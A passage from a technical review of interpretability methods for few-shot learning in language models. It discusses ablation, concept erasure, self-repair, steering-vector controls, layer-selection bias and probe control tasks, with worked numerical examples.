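5. Add back the difference between the right task's mean state and the overall mean, and measure accuracy again. Then do the same with a wrong task's mean.

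The last step serves the same purpose as Elazar and colleagues' restored labels, but without fine-tuning. Suppose erasure lowers accuracy from 80% to 25%, close to the level without demonstrations. If adding back the correct task's mean restores most of the lost accuracy, and adding another task's mean produces that task's answers, then the model depends on that linear representation. If accuracy stays low with the correct mean, either the erasure damaged something else, or the model needs task information that varies from prompt to prompt, which a fixed mean can't supply.

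If accuracy barely falls, the result would be harder to interpret, because the layers after the intervention still have access to the demonstrations and might recover the task from them. Erasing the task at every later layer would make this less likely, but the experimenter would have to fit the transformations in order. *LEACE* erases the label at one layer, runs the model to the next, and fits the next transformation to the resulting states. Transformations fitted separately to the intact model could miss information that later layers encode differently after the first erasure.

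The same experiment could test whether pretrained models treat familiar and novel tasks separately. The experimenter would fit the erasure to ordinary tasks only, then apply it to prompts for those tasks and for writing a word twice. If accuracy fell sharply on the ordinary tasks but not on writing a word twice, that would match the result in the small transformers. But the experimenter should also leave one ordinary task out of the fit. If accuracy on that task held up equally well, the simpler explanation would be that different tasks use different directions, whether or not they are familiar.

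## Redundant pathways and compensation

An ablation can leave few-shot accuracy unchanged because the model has a second route to the same answer, as in the OR-gate example. The second route may be active all the time, or it may take over only when the first one fails.

Suppose again that a model names 80 of 100 capitals correctly with demonstrations and 20 without, and that either of two pathways, A or B, is enough alone to reach 80. On each of the 60 questions that depend on the demonstrations, the best wrong answer scores 2, and the right answer gets its score only from A and B. The model gives the answer with the higher score.

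With static redundancy, both pathways are always active, and each adds 3 to the right answer. With compensation, A adds 3 and B adds nothing, but B adds 3 if A is missing. The right answer's lead is its score minus 2:

| Pathways ablated | Accuracy in both cases | Lead with static redundancy | Lead with compensation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 80% | 4 | 1 |
| A | 80% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 80% | 1 | 1 |
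| Both | 20% | −2 | −2 |

Each pathway is sufficient, because accuracy stays at 80% when only that pathway is left. Neither is necessary, but at least one must remain for accuracy to stay at that level. An experimenter who ablated only A and found no change in accuracy couldn't tell whether A was irrelevant or sufficient on its own.

Measuring the lead helps with static redundancy, where ablating A lowers it from 4 to 1, but not with compensation, where the lead doesn't change either. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the intact model, a dormant backup such as B can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component. Both can have the same activations and gradients, and ablating either one can have zero effect.

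*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) describes something close to static redundancy in models that answer questions about images. The researchers ablated a group of 21 heads in Qwen-VL 7B that promote answers from general knowledge over what the image shows. In 85.5% of the examples where ablating the whole group changed the answer, ablating any one head alone did not. Individual ablations still lowered the promoted answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points. In PaliGemma 3B, the share was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

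The amount of redundancy can also depend on training. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that ablating just two heads that attend to the preceding token brought an ordinary model's accuracy close to zero. Ablating such heads reduced accuracy less in two models with modified training.

When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but left the function-vector heads intact, few-shot accuracy in the larger models fell about as much as when they ablated random heads. Perhaps induction heads contribute nothing, or perhaps the function-vector heads can compensate for their loss. Ablating the induction heads in a model that has already lost its function-vector heads would help distinguish these explanations, as long as accuracy is still high enough for a further drop to be measurable.

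### How large compensation is

An ablation has a total effect and a direct effect. The total effect is the change in the output when all later components can respond. The direct effect is the change when they keep their outputs from the intact run, so that only the ablated component's own contribution to the answer's score disappears. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure compensation as the difference:

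$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the total change in the correct token's score, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct contribution to that score. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues, in *The Hydra Effect*, measured compensation in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts without demonstrations. They ablated a whole attention layer by replacing its output at the last token with its output from other prompts. In two examples, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer after they ablated an earlier layer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost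 score.

Compensation was also quite regular at some depths. After ablations at layer 23 of 32, the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation across prompts, and nearly all the compensation came from feed-forward layers. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause.

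Ablating a component can also have no effect because a later component always cancels its output. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has input $u$, a component $x = u$ and output $y = x + f(x, u)$. If $f = -x$, the output is always 0. If $f$ is 0 when $x$ is intact and $u$ when $x$ is ablated, the output is always $u$. Ablating $x$ doesn't change the output in either case, but $f$ replaces $x$ only in the second.

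Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on ordinary text in several model families. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

Part of this self-repair comes from normalization rather than from other heads or neurons. Before decoding, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and the remaining components contribute more to each token's score. Suppose the right token's score is 10, of which the ablated head contributes 0.5. If the smaller factor scales the rest up by 2%, the new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

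Rushing and Nanda estimate that the change in the final LayerNorm scaling factor after ablation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. For one head in Pythia-160M, they compared three ablation methods on the tokens where the head contributed most. The factor shrank on every token with zero ablation, on 99% with mean ablation and on 91% with resampling. They therefore suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the factor at its original value.

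The clearest case of some heads compensating for others is in GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". When Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads that write the right name, its lead over the wrong name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined direct contribution of eight backup heads, which earlier research had identified, rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues also held those eight at their original outputs, the lead fell by another 0.57, so the change in the backup heads explains part of the compensation.

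The formula can also indicate self-repair when no other component takes over the ablated component's role. Suppose an early component adds 1 to the right answer's score, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the early component removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3, and the formula gives self-repair of 0.7. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that behave this way, and a few of them often accounted for much of a layer's self-repair. But these neurons varied from prompt to prompt, and Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

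### Compensation as a fixed opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components already push against an earlier one in the intact run, in proportion to its signal. They say that ablating the earlier component weakens this push, and that experimenters have mistaken the change for a reaction to damage.

One study examined true–false judgement without demonstrations in four models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the asserted fact. The study found one or two core neurons in each model that strongly affect the verdict. Replacing these neurons' values with those from the paired false statement reduced the correct verdict's lead over the incorrect one by 53–57%.

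They then put every intervention on a core neuron on one scale. Let $a$ be the neuron's activation on a statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner, with midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and contrast $\Delta = a' - a$. Setting the activation to $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 swaps in the partner statement's value.

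Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Zero ablation then has a dose of −2 on the true statement, which pushes towards "false" more strongly than the false statement itself would. On the false statement the dose is +2, so zeroing the neuron doubles the signal it was meant to remove.

Mean ablation can also miss the intended change in activation. If the average activation is 4 and another pair of statements has activations of 4.5 and 4.1, replacing 4.5 with 4 lowers the activation by 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 difference between the two statements.

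For each later component $r$, Ahmad and colleagues measured its support for the right verdict, $E_r$, with the core held at various doses. They did this by replacing the component's activation with its value on the partner statement and recording how much the right verdict's lead fell. They propose the law

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is the component's support when the core carries no signal, and $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly the component responds to the core. A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ is called a counterweight, and one with a positive $\gamma_r$ is called a relay.

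One counterweight neuron in Gemma-2-9B had a combined support of −2.1 over the two statements in the intact model, and +1.1 with the core fully swapped. A straight line between these points gives about −0.5 at a dose of 0, so removing the core's signal would seem to produce 1.6 points of compensation, even though the neuron followed the same rule throughout.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions, chosen because their output weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at +½ and −½ with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Beyond a full swap, the responses levelled off. The slopes tended to be steeper where a component's input weights were better aligned with the core neuron's output, which suggests the connection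 exists before any ablation.

This is good evidence against a component that switches on at one level of damage. But each point on the lines is an average over roughly 480 to 600 pairs of statements. If the component switched on at a different level for each pair, the average could still rise smoothly. Plotting the response for individual pairs would help rule this out.

In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test on the name task followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. This is compatible with the hand-off Gong and colleagues observed, because a head can support the right name in the intact model and still have a negative slope if its support grows when the main heads' signal weakens. In that case, "opposition" is a little misleading, since the head was already helping overall.

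Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The difference may be partly due to the intervention, since swapping an activation does not necessarily shrink the residual stream.

The dose scale would carry over easily to few-shot prompts. The experimenter could pair prompts that have the same query but demonstrate different tasks, such as naming Kenya's capital and naming its official language. The core would be the part of the function-vector heads' output that differs between the tasks. However, a few-shot task has many alternatives, unlike a true/false verdict, so a replacement that is neutral between two tasks may favour one side of another pair. The linear law may not carry over, because the later layers have to use the task signal to compute an answer, which is more complicated than passing on a verdict.

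### Instructions and demonstrations

A model can also get its task from a written instruction. On about 50 tasks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 84.6% accuracy with ten demonstrations, 85.1% with good instructions and 7.7% with neither. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* compares the attention heads that models use to get the task from demonstrations with those they use to get it from instructions.

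Davidson and colleagues used patching to find the 20 most effective heads for demonstrations and the 20 most effective for instructions. The corrupted prompts contained shuffled demonstrations in the first case, and unrelated tokens, Wikipedia text or an instruction for another task in the second. Only seven heads were in both sets in the two three-billion-parameter Llama models, and only four in the two eight-billion-parameter ones. Some of the difference may come from the corruption, since shuffled demonstrations still show what kind of answer to give, while unrelated text doesn't.

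Injecting both function vectors at the same layer gave higher accuracy than either vector alone in three of the four models. The exception was the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where the chosen layer seems to have been a poor choice. But adding the same vector twice sometimes worked just as well, so part of the benefit comes from a stronger intervention rather than additional information.

The different heads are still good evidence that a model has more than one route to the same task, but they don't show that both routes are active in an ordinary few-shot run, which contains no instruction. To test how far the routes can replace each other, one could give the model both an instruction and demonstrations, then ablate each set of heads separately and both together. If accuracy stayed high after each separate ablation but fell sharply after the joint one, the result would match the table for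 pathways A and B.

### Designs for redundant pathways

Joint ablation is the most direct test for redundancy, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-J's heads alone form 100,128 pairs and about 15 million groups of three. Gong and colleagues avoid this by starting from a known set of main heads. They ablate each remaining head twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and rank the remaining heads by how much their effect grows.

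In the example with two pathways, if B compensates, its effect on the lead grows from 0 to 3 after A is removed. With static redundancy, the effect is 3 both before and after the removal. Accuracy can't be used to distinguish the cases, because in both of them ablating B doesn't change accuracy while A is present and lowers it by 60 percentage points once A is gone.

On the name task in GPT-2 Small, this ranking put a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based only on the intact model. The method worked less well in 12 tests with other groups of heads and kinds of prompt. Its ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of them, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

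For few-shot prompts, the function-vector heads would be a natural starting set. In all six settings that Wang tested on small Pythia models, zeroing the supporting and suppressing heads together changed the log-odds of the right answer by nearly the sum of the changes from zeroing each group alone, with a difference of at most 0.09. Neither group therefore compensated much for the loss of the other. But Wang ablated each group as a whole, so two supporting heads could still have compensated for each other.

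Another option is to remove the known components and search again from scratch. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for the connections that four models use to represent whether something is alive. The second search found almost nothing, which makes a compact backup unlikely but doesn't rule out one spread over many connections.

Graded doses show whether a later component responds gradually or only after a certain amount of damage. They work best if the experimenter changes all the main carriers of the signal together. In Gemma, swapping one of the two core neurons raised the average support from 12 opposing directions by 0.13, swapping the other raised it by 0.34, and swapping both raised it by 0.43. Changing only one would have understated the response to losing the whole signal.

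Combining ablation with injection can separate heads that supply the task from heads that carry it out. In the abstract-pattern experiment from *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, zeroing the retrieval heads undid most of the benefit of an injected function vector. Zeroing a different group of heads, thought to infer the pattern, left accuracy on ABB patterns unchanged at 89%, so the vector could replace whatever those heads supplied for ABB. On ABA patterns, accuracy fell from 86% to 65%, so the replacement was only partial.

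In a few-shot run, injecting the missing vector after ablating the function-vector heads would serve the same purpose as adding back a task's mean after erasure. If the ablation has no effect, the experimenter can't learn why from injection and has to look for a backup pathway.

Comparing direct and total effects helps find backup components, but the usual comparison doesn't suit task vectors. A function-vector head affects the answer mostly through later layers, which apply the task to the query. If the experimenter holds all of those layers at their original outputs, they still contain the intact run's answer, "Nairobi", and ablating the head appears to do almost nothing. It is better to hold only the suspected backups fixed and let the rest of the model respond.

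In the compensation example, ablating A while holding B at its original output of 0 lowers accuracy to 20%, which shows A's contribution. With static redundancy, B's original output is 3, so the same ablation leaves accuracy at 80%, and detecting the model's dependence on the two pathways requires ablating both.

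## Off-target effects and their controls

An intervention aimed at a task representation usually also changes other things, any of which can raise or lower few-shot accuracy. A very long vector can push activations far outside their ordinary range. A vector can also make the model answer in the right format, or favour words that happen to be right answers, without specifying the task. Almost any intervention can damage the model in general, which lowers accuracy whatever the task.

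### How accuracy can change without the task

Activation size is the easiest of these to measure. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave two models the same prompts with correct and with shuffled labels, and measured how much the last token's state differed between the two versions. The function vectors they injected were 77 times as long as the typical difference in Qwen2.5-7B, on a past-tense task, and 26 times as long in Llama-3.1-8B, on English-to-Spanish translation. In prompts with shuffled labels, these vectors increased the right answer's lead over a wrong one. The increase was 54% (Qwen) and 82% (Llama) of that produced by copying the last token's state from the correctly labeled prompt at every remaining layer. When they shrank the vectors to the length of the typical difference, both figures fell below 2%.

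The choice of layer probably explains part of the mismatch. The vectors were injected at layers 7 and 8, before any of the heads whose outputs they sum, so an ordinary run lacks that signal at those layers. Even so, the later layers received a state quite unlike any that the demonstrations would have produced at that point.

Format can matter even more than the choice of answer. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about images, with two trained vectors in place of the demonstrations. On two datasets, the "context" vector alone raised the share of prompts on which the right answer was the most probable of the task's answers by 10 and 14 percentage points. But the model gave the right answer on only 0.3% and 10.5% of prompts, because its most probable next word usually wasn't one of the task's answers. It also needed the "readout" vector to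 produce them. As with the recognition vectors for text classification, just getting a model to give the right kind of answer can raise accuracy a lot.

A vector can also favour particular output words. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms, where A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". The vectors shifted four models from one answer to another. The researchers then reassigned the letters, so that A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", and added the same vectors. The shift towards the old letter fell from 4.6 to 3.0 on a log-likelihood scale, while the shift towards the intended meaning was −0.3. On another dataset of social judgements, though, the vectors mostly favoured the intended meaning.

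Function vectors can also promote particular output words whether or not those words are correct. When Shih and colleagues assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels, the unmodified models followed the assignment 93% (Qwen) and 70% (Llama) of the time, but the effect of the function vectors did not follow it. Dong and colleagues' analysis of a linear model gives a reason to expect task vectors to promote output words too, because the model's task vector includes a weighted sum of the demonstrated answers.

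An intervention can raise few-shot accuracy just by encouraging the model to copy labels from the demonstrations, especially when there are few possible answers. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* gives the example of matching musicians with instruments, where the dataset contains only four instruments. With five demonstrations, a model could often be right by repeating a label it has seen. Experimenters can control for this by leaving out any demonstration that contains the query's answer.

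General damage is mainly a problem for necessity tests. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) added vectors for behaviours such as flattering the user to four models with seven or eight billion parameters, using settings that seemed to lower scores by at most three percentage points on any of three knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. Accuracy on maths word problems still fell by an average of 10.2 points, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases because each test had just 64 problems. Removing a task direction could do similar damage and make the direction look necessary for the task.

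### One task in different prompt formats

Function vectors carry a lot of information about prompt format. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) wrote few-shot prompts for seven relations, including antonyms, plurals, and causes with their effects. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They used Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

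Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. But vectors from prompts with the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in the larger Llama, even across relations. The multiple-choice vectors remained a separate group when the model had to answer with a word instead of a letter.

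The researchers also looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation regardless of format, and they call the sum of these outputs a concept vector. In all four models, none of the top five such heads were among the top five function-vector heads. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, and their average similarity within a question type was only 0.55.

To compare the two kinds of vector, Opiełka and colleagues used prompts with three antonym pairs followed by two English-to-French translations. For the query "salty", the larger Llama gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49%, and "sweet" only 2%. These are the tokens whose probability rose most after injection of an antonym vector, with the increase in percentage points:

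| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended, French | "su" (+31), "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The French fragments are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", which are reasonable antonyms but in the wrong language. The multiple-choice vector mostly produced the bracket that comes before an answer letter. Across all relations, function vectors had larger effects when formats matched, while concept vectors had weaker but more consistent effects.

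It is therefore safer to interpret an antonym function vector as representing antonyms in a particular kind of prompt than as representing the antonym task in general. Injecting it may raise accuracy partly by supplying the format. After it is removed, the model may still be able to do the same task in another format. If a vector extracted from one format fails when injected into another, that is only weak evidence that the model has no task representation common to both.

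Near-orthogonality doesn't rule out a common task direction either. Suppose each function vector is the sum of a format part of length 3 and a task part of length 1, and different parts are perpendicular to one another. Two tasks in the same format then have a cosine similarity of 0.9, while one task in two formats has a similarity of only 0.1, even though its task part is the same in both. Opiełka and colleagues argue that cosine similarity should detect a shared linear representation, but here it would nearly miss one. A better test would subtract the average over tasks within each format and compare what remains.

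The patching results suggest that the two prompt formats share something. In the larger Llama, patching a single head's output from multiple-choice prompts into corrupted open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23. Patching from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones raised it by at most 0.02. None of the top five concept-vector heads ranked in the top five in any of these tests, and concept vectors had almost no effect in prompts without demonstrations. The stability of concept vectors across formats is therefore not evidence that they produce few-shot accuracy.

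Smaller changes in format seem to matter less. Nadaf extracted vectors from prompts with one of eight wordings and injected them into prompts with another. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered accuracy by less than ten percentage points on plurals, antonyms and the past tense. The largest drop was 17.6 points, on translation into Spanish. But all eight wordings are open-ended and name the task, so the vector had less information to add.

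### What each control excludes

No single control deals with all of these alternatives:

| Control | Alternative it tests |
| --- | --- |
| Random direction of equal length | Any push of that size would have the same effect |
| Vector of another task | Any task vector would do, perhaps because it provides the format |
| Vector built with shuffled labels | The words and template are enough without the right pairing |
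| A write that should change nothing | The intervention code itself alters the output |
| Accuracy on unrelated tasks | The intervention harms the model in general |
| Layer and strength chosen on separate data | The result is the luckiest of many attempts |

Random directions are the most common control and one of the weakest. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found in *SteerCheck* that the cosine similarity between random directions and a vector for resisting flattery in Qwen3-14B had a standard deviation of only 0.014. Such directions are almost perpendicular to the vector, so outperforming them shows little more than that direction matters. Equal-rank controls for subspace patches have the same weakness. Two directions of equal length can also disturb the model to very different degrees, so Luo and colleagues adjusted each direction's strength until all of them changed the model's predictions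 on neutral prompts by the same amount.

A single random direction isn't a sufficient control, because it can have an effect of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one such direction shifted the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two strengths. A control is also informative only if the real intervention works. Cheng and Zhang report 0% transfer from random states and from noise on four pairs of tasks. The real donor states reached 95% on one pair but at most 10% on the other three, so the controls are informative only for the first pair.

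Another task's vector is a much stricter control than a random direction. Shih and colleagues rescaled it to the length of the right task's vector. In Llama, the right vector scored 0.82 on their scale and the wrong one −0.03. In Qwen, the right vector scored 0.54, a random direction 0.18, and the wrong task's vector 0.67. Compared only with the random direction, the right vector in Qwen would have looked reasonably specific to its task. The measure may partly explain the Qwen result, because the wrong answer was the correct output for some other word, so any vector that increased Qwen's attention to the query could have raised the score.

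Controls with shuffled labels can fail by staying too close to the real vector. Luo and colleagues built their vector by averaging the differences within pairs of contrasting examples. For the control, they reversed a random selection of the pairs, hoping to cancel the concept, but a quarter of the resulting directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original. If every pair differs along the same direction, reversing some of them changes only the length and sign of the sum, and rescaling then restores the length. Four of the 320 shuffled directions had a larger effect than the real vector, but all four had a similarity above 0.8 with it, so they were hardly independent controls.

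For few-shot prompts, one could instead extract the control vector from demonstrations with shuffled labels. These demonstrations still show what kind of answer to give, so the control vector may contain some information about the task. If it restores accuracy as well as the vector from correctly labeled demonstrations does, the correct pairing of inputs and labels wasn't needed for that effect.

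Accuracy on unrelated tasks matters when injecting a direction as well as when removing one. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports that steering with random directions towards one of three target tasks lowered average accuracy over 11 tasks by about 8 to 33 percentage points. On some other target tasks, random directions produced modest gains. An experimenter who measured only those targets might have mistaken a harmful random direction for a useful task vector. In ablation studies, leaving intact the heads that correlate with the chosen ones addresses a related concern.

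### A worked case

*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) combined several of these controls. Its prompts describe the task in words instead of demonstrating it, but the design would also suit few-shot prompts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to give the next item, the previous item or the mirror image in a 16-item sequence: the numbers 0 to 15, the letters a to p, or four-digit binary strings. Shan tested whether the difference between two operations, measured on one sequence, would switch the operation on another.

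In one example, Shan took the model's state for the number 3 when the task was "previous", subtracted its state for 3 when the task was "next", and added the difference to the state for the letter i in a "next" prompt. If this difference carries the operation, the model's answer should move from j towards h. At each layer, Shan compared the real difference with 37 controls: a difference between the wrong pair of operations, 32 random directions, and four writes that should change nothing (adding zeros, an identity patch, and overwriting the state with itself in two ways). The wrong-operation and random vectors had the same length as the real one.

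Here are the average results for the successful case, as a share of the gap in log-odds between the two operations:

| Intervention | Share of the gap |
| --- | --- |
| Real difference | 55% |
| Wrong operation | 29% |
| Random directions | 3% |
| Writes that should change nothing | 0% |

Comparing with random directions alone would suggest that nearly all of the effect is specific to the operation, but the wrong-operation control reduces the specific part to about half. This is possibly because the score rises whenever the model moves away from "next", so a difference such as "mirror image minus next" would raise it even though it points to the wrong task. The advantage over the wrong operation was 37 percentage points in one direction between numbers and letters, but only 16 in the other.

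This was one of 36 candidates, one for each combination of two wordings, three pairs of sequences and six changes of operation. If all 36 were useless and each had a 5% chance of passing, 1.8 would pass on average. Shan therefore fixed the list in advance and tightened the threshold to account for 36 tests. A candidate also had to beat the random and wrong-operation controls in both directions. Five candidates passed on the first set of data and three on the second, but only one passed on both.

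The method did not fail 35 times, because Shan tested only candidates whose tasks the model could already do reliably, which left 12 in the first split and six in the second. Of the four candidates that passed only in the first split, two did not qualify for testing in the second, and two were tested but missed the threshold. Both splits covered the same 16 positions in each sequence, so the second split checked whether the first result was due to luck but did not test new items. Shan also repeated the analysis of the successful candidate with different software and got the same estimates, which makes a software bug unlikely but adds no new data. The evidence is limited to one model, one wording and two layers.

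### Choosing the layer and strength

Most injection experiments try many layers and strengths. If the experimenter reports the best score on the same queries used to choose the layer and strength, that score will be too high even when the vector has no effect.

Reporting the best score from many settings can make a useless vector look effective. Suppose a vector corrects as many answers as it spoils, so that accuracy would stay at 20% over a very large number of queries. The experimenter tries 32 layers and eight strengths, or 256 settings, on 50 queries. If the scores varied independently, the best would average 37%. Neighbouring settings give similar scores, so the inflation is usually smaller, but even the best of 20 independent scores would average 31%. If few-shot accuracy is 80%, a score of 31% gives the useless vector a recovery rate of 18%. On new queries, the chosen setting would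 fall back to about 20%. A larger test set also reduces the inflation. With 500 queries, the best of 20 independent scores would average only 23%.

Nadaf reports the best accuracy over all layers and at least eight strengths, on tasks with 60 to 95 word pairs. Picking the best of so many settings can inflate accuracy by chance. This can't explain accuracies above 90%, but it could matter for vectors near 10%, the level at which Nadaf counts a vector as working. Li and colleagues removed this bias by using at most 50 queries per task to choose the layer and testing the vector on the rest.

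When Raj fixed 109 settings and tested them on new examples, the average gain in the intended behaviour fell only from 0.125 to 0.124. But of the 24 settings that had seemed to lower scores by no more than one percentage point on each of the three benchmarks, only nine met that limit on new questions. Some of the other 15 may have failed only because Raj's confidence bounds were conservative. Still, selection favours settings whose side effects look small by chance, so the experimenter should measure accuracy on unrelated tasks again, with new questions, after choosing the setting.

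## Decoding the task and using it

Probes, which predict a label such as the task from recorded activations, are easier to use than interventions, but high probe accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Cheng and Zhang's probe identified the task perfectly at positions where patching never switched the task.

### How a probe can succeed where an intervention fails

The task information a probe decodes may be a by-product of something else. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models can encode linguistic properties that their main task doesn't require. In few-shot prompts, if the capitals prompts contain countries and the past-tense prompts contain verbs, a probe can tell the tasks apart by the kind of word alone, even if the model has learned nothing from the demonstrations.

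A model's state can also contain information that later computation doesn't use. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) fitted a direction along which the state at the last prompt token tracked a count, then moved the state along it. This edit almost never changed the answer, even when it was 57% as large as the distance between two genuine count states. At the last layer, copying a donor's whole state transferred the donor's answer in 20 out of 20 trials per model. Copying everything except the count coordinate worked equally well, while copying only that coordinate never transferred the answer. The experiment shows that this direction doesn't carry the answer, but it doesn't identify what does, because the coordinate makes up only 3–9% of the squared difference between two count states.

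Even if the model uses the information, the probe may find the wrong direction, because a classifier also uses coordinates that only help it cancel noise. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) compared two ways of classifying three kinds of failure on medical tasks. The probe's weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.23–0.54 with vectors built by contrasting examples, yet the two methods were about equally accurate (51.2% and 51.5%, with a random control at 34.6%). An experimenter therefore can't use accuracy to decide which direction to remove.

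### Control tasks

The probe's own training can also produce high accuracy. With enough parameters and examples, a probe can memorise which label goes with which word, even if the model represents only the word's identity. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

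| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network scores 97.3% on the real task and the linear probe scores 97.2%, but the large network is much better at memorising. Its score is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

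Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 and 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to identify there, not because that layer represents parts of speech better.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unnatural because each word always has the same label, whereas in real language a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best possible model for the control memorises the training words and guesses the most common label for new ones. A low control score may therefore mean only that the representation makes words hard to identify.

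A control task for a few-shot probe would give each query word a random task label and keep that label the same in every prompt. A high score on this control would show that the probe can succeed by recognising words. It would also help to use the same words in every task and test the probe on words it wasn't trained on. But a probe that scores well on the real task and poorly on the control could still be decoding a by-product that the model doesn't use to produce its answers, so the control can't replace an intervention.

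### Removing what a probe reads

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) used linear probes and then ablations to study a 27-million-parameter model that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states, one more often than the other. On Sudoku, probes on the slower state detected with about 88% accuracy whether a cell broke a row, column or box rule. Projecting out the probes' directions affected the model's performance about as little as projecting out random directions, but zeroing the whole slow state at every step lowered the accuracy of the filled-in cells by 19.3 percentage points.

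This shows that the probe directions have no special importance, but it doesn't show that the model ignores rule violations. A new probe might still find the violations in the remaining dimensions, as it might after a single round of iterative nullspace projection. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found this when it removed ten-dimensional language subspaces from four models. In three of them, the original probe's accuracy fell to 24–36%, but a retrained probe still identified the language almost perfectly. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore recommends training a new probe after every ablation. In its own models, erasing the whole readable subspace harmed performance, so single-direction ablation had been misleading. The 88% is also hard to judge, because Rodrigues and Kang report it without the accuracy they would get by always guessing the more common answer.

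Their maze results are better evidence that probe accuracy is a poor guide to what the model uses. Probes could detect whether the model had found a valid path about equally well from the slow state (95.7%) and the fast one (92.1%), but intervening on the two states had very different effects. Patching in the fast state from another maze after the first few steps destroyed 43–56% of valid paths, while patching the slow state did little until the last step. Zeroing the states at every step gave the opposite ranking, with a loss of 32.5 percentage points for the slow state and 8.5 for the fast one.

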